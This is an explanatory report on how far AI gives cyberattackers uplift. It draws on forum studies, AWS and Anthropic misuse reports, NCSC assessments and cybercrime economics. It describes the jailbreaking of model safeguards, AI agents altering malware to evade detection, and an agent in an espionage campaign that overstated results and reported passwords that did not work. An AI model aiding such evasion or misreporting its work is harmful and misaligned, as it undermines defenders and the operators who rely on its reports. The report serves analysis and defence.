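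In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, participants gave a much lower probability for a narrower question. In early 2026 they put a 15 per cent chance on an AI-enabled attack by a state seriously disrupting critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July. To count, an attack had to be credibly reported to have used AI and be attributed to a state. An attack could easily fail one of those conditions for lack of evidence, so the 15 per cent is partly a forecast of what investigators could establish.

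Some estimates have not been published. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute writes in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, that the institute has completed private research on AI and cybersecurity risk and plans to publish some of it.

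## What has been observed in real attacks

By late 2026, there was some evidence of how attackers had used AI, from studies of criminals' forum discussions, company reports on particular attackers, and government agencies' first descriptions of AI-assisted incidents. The evidence seems at first to conflict. Novices on open criminal forums seemed to get little out of AI up to mid-2026, while company reports describe individuals and small groups using it to attack dozens or even hundreds of targets.

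### Criminals on open forums

The largest study of what criminals say about AI is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched CrimeBB, a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, for AI-related words. They kept the 97,895 threads that began between 1 November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 10 December 2025, and used software to sort them by topic.

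Two researchers then analysed 3,203 of these threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. Some of the 3,203 were a random sample, some came from each topic, and an AI model flagged the rest as apparently about using AI to write code or hack. The flagged threads alone would have been misleading, because they were mostly long discussions among the small minority interested in AI coding. The model flagged only 2.7 per cent of all the threads, and about a fifth of those were irrelevant.

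Hughes and colleagues found much interest in AI but little successful use of it for hacking. Many novices asked for free access to chatbots advertised as having no safeguards, but hardly anyone reported achieving anything with them. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Novices who tried to write their own attack software with AI often couldn't tell why it failed, and they usually got more use from ready-made scripts from the forums.

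People who could already program got more out of AI, mainly by saving time on ordinary coding, often for legitimate jobs or hobbies. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability, and no serious malware for sale with AI built in. AI made more difference to schemes that were already heavily automated and earned little per victim, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

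AISI's experts have found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, sometimes within hours. Forum members in the study, however, complained from late 2024 that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to open-weight models, which they found slower and less useful. Safeguards that experts can defeat may therefore still hold back people with less skill and patience.

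A second sample extends the data to 10 July 2026 and brings the total to 175,290 threads. The researchers read 575 threads from the new period. From January 2026, large numbers of forum members started using Claude for coding, much as legitimate programmers did. Newcomers still complained that they could not get useful results without expertise, and people who used agents mostly had them do dull administrative work or run bots. Hughes and colleagues found no evidence, up to mid-2026, of major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime.

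The sample grew by about 77,000 threads covering seven months, compared with 98,000 for the previous three years, so AI-related threads may have become about four times as frequent. Some of that increase could come from changes in what the database collected, and a thread that mentions AI does not show that anyone used it successfully.

According to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the findings passed peer review before a workshop in June 2026. The later sample runs into July, so that review cannot have covered all of it.

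The study's main weakness is that it covers forums that anyone can join. Organised gangs and state groups rarely discuss their work there, and a criminal who has found a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that earlier innovations soon led to a trade in tools and guides, and that they would have expected the same with AI. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on there being something to sell. When forum members asked for certain AI-driven bots, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own products. A mainstream agent that works well enough could spread among criminals without creating much of a market.

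### A weak attacker with hundreds of victims

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes the clearest published case of a weak attacker using AI to reach many victims. The attacker was a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, who apparently wanted money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic between a network and the internet) in over 55 countries, although some belonged to the same organisation. In several organisations, the attacker also took over the system that manages employees' accounts and tried to reach the backups, which attackers often do before deploying ransomware.

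AWS rates the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write software and work out what to do next inside a victim's network. AWS judges that this much custom software would normally indicate a well-resourced development team.

Even with AI, the attacker repeatedly failed against all but the easiest targets, according to the attacker's own notes. The attacker could not adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan, and usually moved on to another victim. In the terms of SaferAI's risk models, this looks like a large volume uplift and a much smaller efficacy uplift.

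Even AI's effect on the scale of the attack is hard to measure. The firewalls had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, so someone with ready-made tools might have got into many of the same devices without AI. However, a person of this ability would probably have done less once inside without AI's help.

AWS could describe the case in such detail because the attacker had left plans, source code and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. Those files are better evidence of AI use than the attack alone would be. But AWS cites no outside confirmation of what AI contributed, and it published its report only two days after the last recorded activity, on 20 February according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026).

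### Small groups and many targets

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows four that did not clearly involve a state.

| Attacker | Scale | What AI added, according to Anthropic | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets linked to European politics | Much of the scouting and software development, including a search engine for stolen personal data | Chose the targets, directed the agents and published the data |
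| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | More than a terabyte from one company, and data on about 200 customers of another | Nearly all the work in some of the thefts | Set general goals and demanded payment |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted, with at least two companies compromised | Vulnerability research around the clock | Developed the system, used its results and took part in intrusions |
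| A Russian-speaking extortionist | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Attacks on many targets at once | Set the limits of the work for each target |

Anthropic concludes from such cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The case studies support this less clearly than they seem to, because Anthropic does not establish what most of these people could do without AI. One of the undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at another. The ShinyHunters affiliates seem to belong to an established criminal collective. The hacktivist built a lot of software with AI, but may have already been a capable programmer.

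These cases are therefore better evidence that AI lets skilled individuals do the work of a team than that it turns novices into professionals. On RAND's scale, OC2 attackers would be able to do some of what once took the ten professionals of OC3. That could matter a great deal, because there are far more OC2 attackers than OC3 attackers.

Anthropic also reports that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, though some involved new vulnerabilities. The hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw to get into at least four websites. The Chinese-speaking group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and tested them in its own laboratory. It also collected more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in network equipment in one month, some of which may have been false alarms. In the forum study, by contrast, nobody gave a credible account of finding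 a new vulnerability with AI.

Several attackers did not pay for the AI they used. The hacktivist worked for a month on access stolen from legitimate customers, and some of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's AI account to attack other organisations. Stolen access makes a model's price a weaker barrier and can make the attacker's activity look like the account owner's. Criminals who buy cheap access also risk being cheated. Anthropic describes one group that sold discounted "Claude" access, supplied a different model and stole its customers' logins. The forum study also found that fake offers of Claude access rose during 2026.

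Anthropic stopped the operations, informed the authorities and shared what it had learned with other companies where it thought appropriate. Its account of these four cases relies on its own investigations, which press coverage publicized but did not verify. CyberScoop, for example, reported the claim that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals, citing Anthropic.

### Espionage by states

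In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The company could confirm only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

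People made the main decisions. They chose the targets and decided when to begin an attack, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval. The agent often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so people had to check its output carefully.

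The 80 to 90 per cent figure describes how the group divided the work between people and AI. It does not measure uplift, which is how much less the group would have achieved without AI. A state-sponsored group could presumably have attacked the same organisations with more staff or more time. It is also unclear whether the estimate includes the work of building the system that coordinated the agents. Less capable attackers could not easily have built such a system in 2025, but by September 2026 Anthropic had found that publicly available software reproduced much of it.

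Anthropic investigated the campaign over ten days and could see only the group's use of Claude. It notified the authorities and affected organisations, but cites no outside body that confirmed AI's share of the work. Hughes and colleagues mention a published rebuttal citing a high failure rate.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a more successful state campaign. Anthropic links it to Russia and considers that attribution consistent with public reporting about Midnight Blizzard, a well-known espionage group. The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones. They took email from at least eight organisations and also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

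This group used AI at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software began to detect the group's malware, AI agents altered the malware until the software no longer detected it. People set the targets and stepped in mostly to refine the automated system. The main gain was apparently speed, since defenders normally slow an attacker down each time they learn to detect one of its tools. A group of this kind already had the skills for serious espionage, so the campaign provides little evidence about whether AI has enabled new states to join the top tier.

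According to Anthropic, Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on a method of theft and malware delivery that the group used. The report supports that part of the account, but it does not confirm how much of the work AI did.

### The rise since September 2026

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC announced in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post by three of its staff, that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency has no AI product to sell, and it sees a wider range of attacks than any one AI developer because it learns about incidents from victims, whichever model the attacker used.

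*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving software that coordinates AI agents. Its developers had intended it for authorised security tests, but attackers combined it with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent product of this kind. That product was reportedly also used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October.

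The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting weaknesses defenders already knew about, and that the agents ran tools a typical attacker could already get. It still described the result as "an uplift in capability", because agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. For example, any attacker who finds an exposed password can use it, but a person might overlook it for years while an agent finds it in minutes.

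People were still involved in at least some of the attacks. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some incidents caused downtime, while others gave the attacker a foothold that agents or people could use later. The NCSC thinks organisations could prevent nearly everything it has seen by following standard security practice.

Martin gives no figure for the "marked" rise. It could be from five incidents to 20 or from 500 to 800, and these would have very different implications for the number of capable attackers. Part of the rise could also come from defenders learning to recognise the agents, which are "noisy", or easy to detect. The NCSC warns that future versions may be quieter, in which case reported incidents could fall while attacks increased.

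Officials had been more cautious three weeks earlier. AI was helping software makers find and fix vulnerabilities at an unprecedented rate, but Martin reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true, because Martin's concerns newly discovered vulnerabilities and the later one concerns attacks on old weaknesses.

The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the rate of nationally significant incidents held fairly steady between the previous October and the NCSC's annual conference earlier in the year, although foreign governments by then accounted for most of them. That count predates the rise in AI-assisted attacks and leaves out the many smaller victims whom a weak attacker with an AI agent would be most likely to reach.

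The timing helps to reconcile the NCSC's statement with the forum study. The forum data end in July, and the cases in Anthropic's report end in August. If coordinating software and capable open-weight models became widely used only in the autumn, neither source could have captured the change. It is too early to tell whether novices account for much of the change, because a skilled criminal running the same software against thousands of organisations would also produce a marked rise.

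### Why known cases are a skewed sample

AI developers can only see misuse of their own models. The attacker in the AWS case used at least two commercial services, so no single provider would have seen the whole operation. As criminals move to open-weight models, company reports will cover a smaller share of AI-assisted attacks.

A lack of known cases is similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, during the period its 2026 report covers. The models' safeguards may have worked, or attackers may have preferred models that were easier to misuse. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed.

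Careless attackers are easier to catch, so they can be heavily overrepresented among known cases. Suppose 1,000 attackers use AI, of whom 100 are careless and 900 are careful. If investigators catch 30 per cent of the careless attackers and 1 per cent of the careful ones, they will have 30 careless cases and nine careful ones. Careless attackers will then make up about three quarters of the known cases, but only a tenth of the attackers. The AWS case is known in detail because of such carelessness, and one ShinyHunters affiliate also exposed parts of their own infrastructure.

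Careless attackers are probably often unskilled. If so, published cases may overstate the share of attackers using AI who are unskilled, and leave out much of what capable states do. They also leave out novices who ask a chatbot for help, get stuck and give up without attracting the developer's attention.

Investigators who have only the victim's evidence often cannot tell whether the attacker used AI. A phishing email or a piece of malware may look the same whether a person or a model wrote it. AWS inferred the use of AI partly from the style of the attacker's code, such as comments that only restated the code. A better model, or a user who tidied up the code, would leave fewer clues. The label "AI-assisted" is also becoming less informative now that so many ordinary programmers use AI. It covers both an attacker who asked a chatbot to correct a script and one whose agents carried out most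 of an intrusion.

Larger collections of cases depend less on any one story, but they are still not random samples. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators had flagged them. It concluded that "orchestration", roughly the ability to coordinate AI's work, had replaced technical skill as what separated high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 per cent of the accounts, or about 560, had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware.

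That percentage describes only banned accounts, not attackers in general. Requests for malware may be easier for Anthropic's systems to recognise than requests to translate an email or summarise a document. Even if each account belonged to a different person, 832 people would be less than 0.1 per cent of the million or so attackers whom Halstead and Righetti place at OC1. The analysis is therefore more useful for learning how detected attackers use Claude than for estimating how many attackers use AI.

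Incentives also affect what gets published. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies benefit from presenting small experiments as a major new threat. AI developers have mixed motives, since a report of misuse is embarrassing but also shows that the company monitors its customers and that its models are powerful. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so they are good evidence of what some attackers can do but not of what most achieve.

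None of these sources has a control group. Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but nobody observed the same attackers working without AI. A three-hour breach would suggest a large uplift if similar attackers needed three days without AI, but very little if they needed four hours.

The prices criminals charge could provide evidence that depends less on catching them. The forum study found people selling AI-generated sexual images of real women for about a dollar each in 2023. Hughes and colleagues suggest that tracking such prices over time could show how well some safeguards work, since criminals can charge for a service only while it is hard for customers to do it themselves.

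## Whether technical skill is what holds attackers back

The known cases include a weak attacker who used AI to get into hundreds of firewalls, and skilled attackers who used it to do the work of a team. Whether AI will greatly enlarge the pool of dangerous attackers depends on what has kept weak attackers weak until now. The argument that it will has five premises:

1. Weak attackers mainly lack technical skill.
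2. AI models can supply that skill.
3. Weak attackers can get the models and use them.
4. Nothing else then stops them.
5. Defenders do not gain as much from AI as attackers do.

How much AI enlarges the pool of capable attackers depends heavily on how rare skill was to begin with. Suppose that 1,000 people want to extort money from companies, and that each needs technical skill, partners they can trust and a way to launder the proceeds. If 5 per cent have the skill, 20 per cent have the partners and 30 per cent can launder money, and these are independent, only three people have everything they need. AI that gave everyone the skill would raise the number to 60, a 20-fold increase. But if half of the 1,000 could already get the skill, for instance by renting it, the number would only double, from 30 to 60. The increase would also be smaller if skilled people tended to have partners and a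 way to launder money too, which seems likely, since people can acquire all three by spending time among criminals.

### Whether skill is scarce

In Google DeepMind's March 2025 framework, Rodriguez and colleagues make a well-developed case that the skill and resources an attack requires are the main barrier, which they call the "cost collapse" argument. Advanced attacks have traditionally required so much time, expertise and infrastructure that only skilled, well-resourced groups could carry them out. If AI greatly reduces what the most demanding stages require, people who lacked the skill or resources before can attempt such attacks. A model's score on a set of challenges does not show whether this has happened, because the model may be good at something that already took little time or expertise.

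The researchers therefore borrow a method from economists, who measure inflation by tracking the price of a representative basket of goods. Their basket contains typical attacks, such as phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, which they chose partly by analysing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. For each attack, they estimate how much AI could cut the cost of the bottleneck stages and build tests around those stages. They propose combining the results into a single score for the change in cost.

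This method can show which technical stage matters most, but not whether technical work matters more than everything else, because its stages end with what the attacker does inside the victim's systems. It therefore leaves out the costs of finding partners or laundering a ransom.

WannaCry and NotPetya offer some independent support, since access to better technical work made the attackers far more dangerous. Both attacks used exploits leaked from an American intelligence agency. Max Smeets, a political scientist at ETH Zurich who studies state cyber forces and ransomware gangs, agrees in a podcast interview that the damage would probably have been limited without the leak (Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*).

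Research on the economics of cybercrime, however, suggests that technical skill is not what holds attackers back. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes a very small core of people who develop exploits, a slightly larger group who package and sell them, and a much larger number who use them. Once suppliers began renting out whole services, customers needed no technical skill. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes the skill barrier as falling "to near zero". If that is right, AI can't lower the barrier much further.

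Reports of attacks may also exaggerate the skill involved. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that almost every cybercrime is described as sophisticated, and argue that people have incentives to misrepresent very ordinary events. For example, a company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if its attackers seem highly skilled. Even advanced AI often doesn't need advanced techniques. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

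But researchers disagree about how easily criminals can buy skill. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of online anonymous markets, gives the usual reasoning that criminals can outsource what they cannot do, which lowers the barriers to entry. Rolf van Wegberg, who wrote a doctoral thesis on these markets, concluded that it is unfounded to fear that criminals can simply buy the technical capabilities they need, and that many barriers remain (TU Delft's *Cybercriminals don’t simply buy their technology off the shelf*).

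Some of this disagreement probably comes from the variety of cybercrime. A customer who rents an attack that floods a website with traffic has to do almost nothing else. A ransomware affiliate who rents the software still has to take over a different network each time. Skill is therefore more likely to be scarce where the work changes with each victim, and AI could add more attackers there than in crimes already available as finished services.

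### Whether models supply the missing skill

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, on their 50 challenges, and it solved 12. It solved 40 per cent of those about avoiding detection but only about 6 per cent of those about exploiting vulnerabilities, partly because the evasion challenges did not usually require a long series of exactly correct commands. The researchers concluded that AI was giving attackers greater speed and scale rather than causing disruptive change.

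The pattern had reversed by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra did far better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at evading detection in Irregular's tests. The two sets of tests are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the stages of an attack that AI makes easier can change within 18 months, so the 2025 conclusion is no longer good evidence of what models can supply. After Zero Energy, the technical ability of the best models is hard to dispute, at least once they are inside a network.

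A more durable objection is that attackers need knowledge of the particular target as well as general skill. In his interview, Smeets points out that sabotaging a power grid or a dam requires people who understand how it works. For Stuxnet, the operation that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, the United States and Israel allegedly built a replica of part of the plant, using centrifuges obtained from Libya, to test their code. A model can explain how a centrifuge works, but a novice would still need one to practise on. In Booz Allen's laboratory, however, models learned to move unfamiliar industrial equipment within minutes, so attackers' lack of engineering knowledge may now protect simpler systems less than it did.

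### Levelling and multiplying

AI could level skill, helping weak attackers most and narrowing the gap between them and experts, or it could multiply skill, helping everyone in proportion to their existing ability and widening the gap. The table illustrates both cases with invented figures.

| Attacker | Companies breached per year without AI | If AI levels skill | If AI multiplies skill |
|---|---|---|---|
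| Novice | 1 | 15 | 5 |
| Expert | 10 | 20 | 50 |

The gap narrows from nine companies to five in one case and widens to 45 in the other, but the novice becomes more dangerous in both. If breaching five companies a year makes someone a serious threat, even an AI that only multiplies skill will increase the number of serious threats.

The evidence that AI narrows the skill gap includes RAND's trial, in which novices appeared to gain more than technical participants, though chance could explain the difference. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a novice who had seen offensive security as a mysterious field for an elite, but who learned with an AI agent and could afterwards do beginner-level tasks alone. This is mainly one person's experience, but it suggests that some uplift would remain even if the person lost access to the AI.

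Hughes and colleagues found more support on criminal forums for the view that AI multiplies existing skill. Many members argued that it mainly helps people who know what to ask for and can spot its mistakes. SaferAI's risk models, by contrast, showed no consistent pattern in whether weak or strong attackers gained more.

The form of the AI probably explains some of the conflict. A chatbot's user has to judge and carry out its advice, which favours skilled people. Technical skill matters much less when an agent needs only a goal. Attackers would still differ in how many agents they could pay for, what access they already had and whether they could make money from a breach. AI could therefore reduce the advantage of technical skill while increasing the advantage of organised groups.

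A trial could separate the two effects by randomly assigning novices and professionals to work either with the same agent or without one. Each person would have several days and more targets than anyone could finish, so that the professionals' scores could still rise. The results would show whether the agent narrowed or widened the gap between the two groups, and how many novices crossed a fixed threshold.

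Criminal markets that sell access to hacked networks could also provide evidence. Many new sellers should appear if AI helps unskilled attackers catch up, while established sellers should each offer more access if AI mainly helps attackers who are already skilled. A fall in price would not distinguish between the two, because supply would rise in both cases. Police could also check whether the people they arrest are increasingly newcomers or the same kinds of offenders as before, with more victims each.

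### Whether weak attackers will get and use the models

The main reason to think weak attackers can get capable models is that open-weight models are, the NCSC estimates, only four to six months behind the frontier. Stolen accounts and jailbreaks provide access even sooner.

Hughes and colleagues, however, argue that safeguards can work without being unbreakable. If a jailbreak stops working after a week, a criminal has to keep finding new ones, which makes it hard to build a business on them. They think this added difficulty and cost has helped prevent large-scale criminal use, although it does not deter a determined attacker. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because a user can keep a working version indefinitely. Forum members found those models slower and less useful, but that disadvantage should shrink as the models improve.

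Some weak attackers may not want help from AI. Many newcomers join forums for company and status as much as for knowledge, and Hughes and colleagues found that members rejected the idea of learning from a chatbot instead of from one another. Old scripts are also cheap, familiar and often good enough. These factors should slow adoption among hobbyists but are less likely to deter attackers who only want money.

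### What else stops criminals

A criminal who has broken into a system still has to profit from it. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examines the theft of American bank passwords. Banks can reverse a transfer made with a stolen password, so thieves need "mules", who receive the money and send it on by a method that can't be reversed. When the bank cancels the first transfer, the mule bears the loss. *Phishing and Money Mules* concludes that recruiting mules, not stealing passwords, appears to be the bottleneck.

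If a gang has 10,000 stolen passwords but only enough money mules to empty 100 accounts, using AI to double the number of passwords earns it nothing more. This obstacle matters less for ransomware, because the victim pays in cryptocurrency, which a bank cannot take back, though the gang must still turn it into ordinary money.

Criminals also have trouble trusting one another and raising funds. Collier and colleagues describe buyers who must find an honest seller in a market full of scams, pay for expensive tools and get them to work. Much of the suppliers' work is dull maintenance and customer service, and some burn out and close their services. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues analyse cybercrime as entrepreneurship, with barriers to entry, obstacles to expansion and eventual limits to growth. According to a Light Blue Touchpaper post about the paper, a malware gang cannot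 raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits.

Competition also limits growth, because more ransomware and botnet operators would be competing for the same servers, infected machines and customers. Hughes and colleagues often saw forum members in 2026 announce that they had finished software with AI, then complain that they could not make money from it. AI may therefore bring in newcomers who soon give up.

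AI may weaken these obstacles too. Smeets worries most about criminals using it to understand what they have stolen. Before AI, a gang that stole gigabytes of documents in a language it could not read had little idea what they contained. With AI, it can quickly find the most damaging material and use it to pressure the victim. Smeets acknowledges that hard evidence of this is lacking.

Agents could also take over the tedious work that makes people quit. Hughes and colleagues imagine an extreme scenario, the "Stand-Alone Complex", in which one person buys a "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box" and lets it run. In their milder scenario, "Vibercrime", AI helps with code and basic administration while the business of cybercrime stays much the same. They found elements of both by mid-2026. Up to December 2025, forum members hardly discussed using agents for the logistics of cybercrime, but in the first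 half of 2026 some were apparently using them for routine administration and maintenance.

Loss of legitimate work could enlarge the pool of attackers even if AI taught novices nothing. Well-paid technology jobs draw skilled people away from crime, and more programmers may consider it if they lose their incomes. During 2026, many forum members reported falling prices for software services and a shortage of freelance work. Hughes and colleagues suggest that some of the main policy responses may lie outside law enforcement.

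The economic obstacles protect least against attackers who are not after money. Someone who releases a destructive worm needs no money mule, customer or reputation for honest dealing. Few people want to do this, but there are so many attackers at the lowest level that even a very small share could be dangerous. The research on cybercrime is therefore a better reason to doubt that a flood of new ransomware gangs will appear than to dismiss the risk of new attackers who only want to cause damage.

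### Why states struggle to build cyber forces

States have money and legal authority, yet many still fail to become effective attackers. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) counts more than 40 states that have publicly set up some form of military cyber command. In *No shortcuts*, a review of Smeets's book of the same name, Nakayama (2023) writes that few states carry out cyber operations, among them North Korea, Iran, China, Russia and the United States.

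Smeets divides what a state needs for offensive cyber operations into five parts: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. He considers people the most important, and they include linguists, lawyers, strategists and experts on the target country as well as programmers. Exploits matter less than most commentary suggests. He quotes Rob Joyce, a former head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, as saying that persistence and focus would get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. In 2016, Russian state hackers cut power in parts of Ukraine with the help of a known vulnerability.

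Infrastructure takes money and preparation. Fancy Bear, a Russian group, spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 American presidential election. That is over nine times the whole budget of an OC2 operation on RAND's scale. States also need databases of possible targets, and simulated networks for training and for testing their tools.

Organisation can hold a state back even when it has everything else it needs. In his interview, Smeets explains that some cyber commands are not allowed to carry out operations in peacetime. Their staff then have little chance to practise, and the commands struggle to recruit, train and keep good people. AI could write tools, translate documents and test code for these commands, but it cannot authorise them to operate.

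Some of what slows states down does not apply to criminals, however. States may have to obey the law, coordinate with allies and pursue a foreign policy goal, while a gang has no military lawyers to consult and can attack whichever company is easiest. Smeets's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that the number of top-tier states will grow suddenly than to doubt that the number of capable criminals will grow.

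Smeets also said he would change his assessment if cyber commands frequently used AI that can do a mid-level engineer's work, backed by the right data and facilities for testing. When he gave the interview, AI could complete only some capture-the-flag challenges. The Astra models, which built their own tools to take over Zero Energy, arguably meet the technical part of his condition. It is much less clear whether many cyber commands have the facilities and authority to use such models well.

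### Whether defenders gain as much

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders can. Martin reports that his argument starts from how much more easily attackers can tell whether they have succeeded. An exploit either works or doesn't, and automated tools handle such clear signals well. Defenders often have no such signal, because a quiet week might mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked.

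Mistakes also harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker may lose little from a failed attack, but a faulty patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows the defence down. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts. He acknowledges that making autonomous defensive action safe enough to use is an unsolved problem.

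His argument applies most strongly to changes in live systems. Software makers can use AI before a product reaches customers, when a mistake does less harm and they can check whether a suspected flaw is real. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, identifies hardening systems and detecting threats as areas where defenders could gain. The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents for government networks and critical infrastructure. Some agents would look for weaknesses and others would defend against them, and a person would not necessarily need to step in, Computer Weekly reports.

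An invented example shows how attackers could gain from AI first and defenders later. Suppose a product has 100 flaws. Without AI, its maker finds 50 before release and attackers find a fifth of the rest, or ten. With AI, attackers find four fifths of the rest, or 40 in a product already on the market. But if AI also helps the maker find 90 of the 100 flaws in its next product before release, attackers find only eight, fewer than they found without AI.

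The first months of this transition did not look disastrous for defenders. Martin reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026. Even the AI-assisted attacks that worried the NCSC in November exploited familiar weaknesses.

The long-term advantage depends on people installing the patches. According to Smeets in 2022, makers of industrial control systems took an average of 150 days to issue a patch, and their customers could take much longer to apply it. AI may also increase the number of flaws if companies use it to write code that nobody checks carefully.

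Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, told Computer Weekly that keeping the balance would take sustained effort and good policy over many years. He was most worried that powerful capabilities were becoming accessible to new attackers. For these attackers, the average standard of defence matters less than the number of organisations that fall far below it. Even if 95 companies in 100 became almost impossible to breach, a novice with an AI agent could still look for the other five.

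## What governments have concluded

Governments also try to judge who gains most from AI, and they have evidence that outside researchers don't see. Britain's NCSC has published three formal assessments of AI and cyberattacks, in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. Each looks about two years ahead, so readers can already check much of the first two against what happened.

### How an official assessment is made

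The NCSC's assessment team combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic research and other open sources. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, its November 2026 assessment, describes this mix in almost the same words as the two earlier assessments. The team belongs to a cross-government body for intelligence analysts, which sets common standards, including a "probability yardstick" that gives each expression of likelihood a fixed range of probabilities.

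| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Some of these terms are easy to misread. "Realistic possibility" means almost an even chance, though it might sound like one in ten. The ranges also matter when judging a forecast afterwards. If the NCSC calls ten events highly likely, eight or nine of them should happen, so one failure would not suggest poor analysis.

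The yardstick covers only likelihood, so if AI is "almost certain" to increase the number of attacks, the increase could be 5 per cent or 500 per cent.

### January 2024: uplift for three groups

In its first assessment, the NCSC graded how much AI would help three groups of attackers over the following two years. The grades, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

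| Part of the attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised criminals | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and getting passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
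| Spreading through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The least skilled attackers gain at least as much as organised criminals in every row except spreading through a network. The grades describe how much each group improves, not how capable it becomes, so the words "from a low base" are important. A novice who used to write unconvincing phishing emails can improve a great deal and still be far less dangerous than an intelligence service.

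The NCSC judged that highly capable states were almost certainly best placed to use AI in advanced cyber operations, mainly because they had more of the necessary training data. It thought AI could produce malware that evades security filters only if trained on good examples of exploits, and saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states had enough malware to do this. It expected novices to benefit indirectly, because capable groups would almost certainly sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay.

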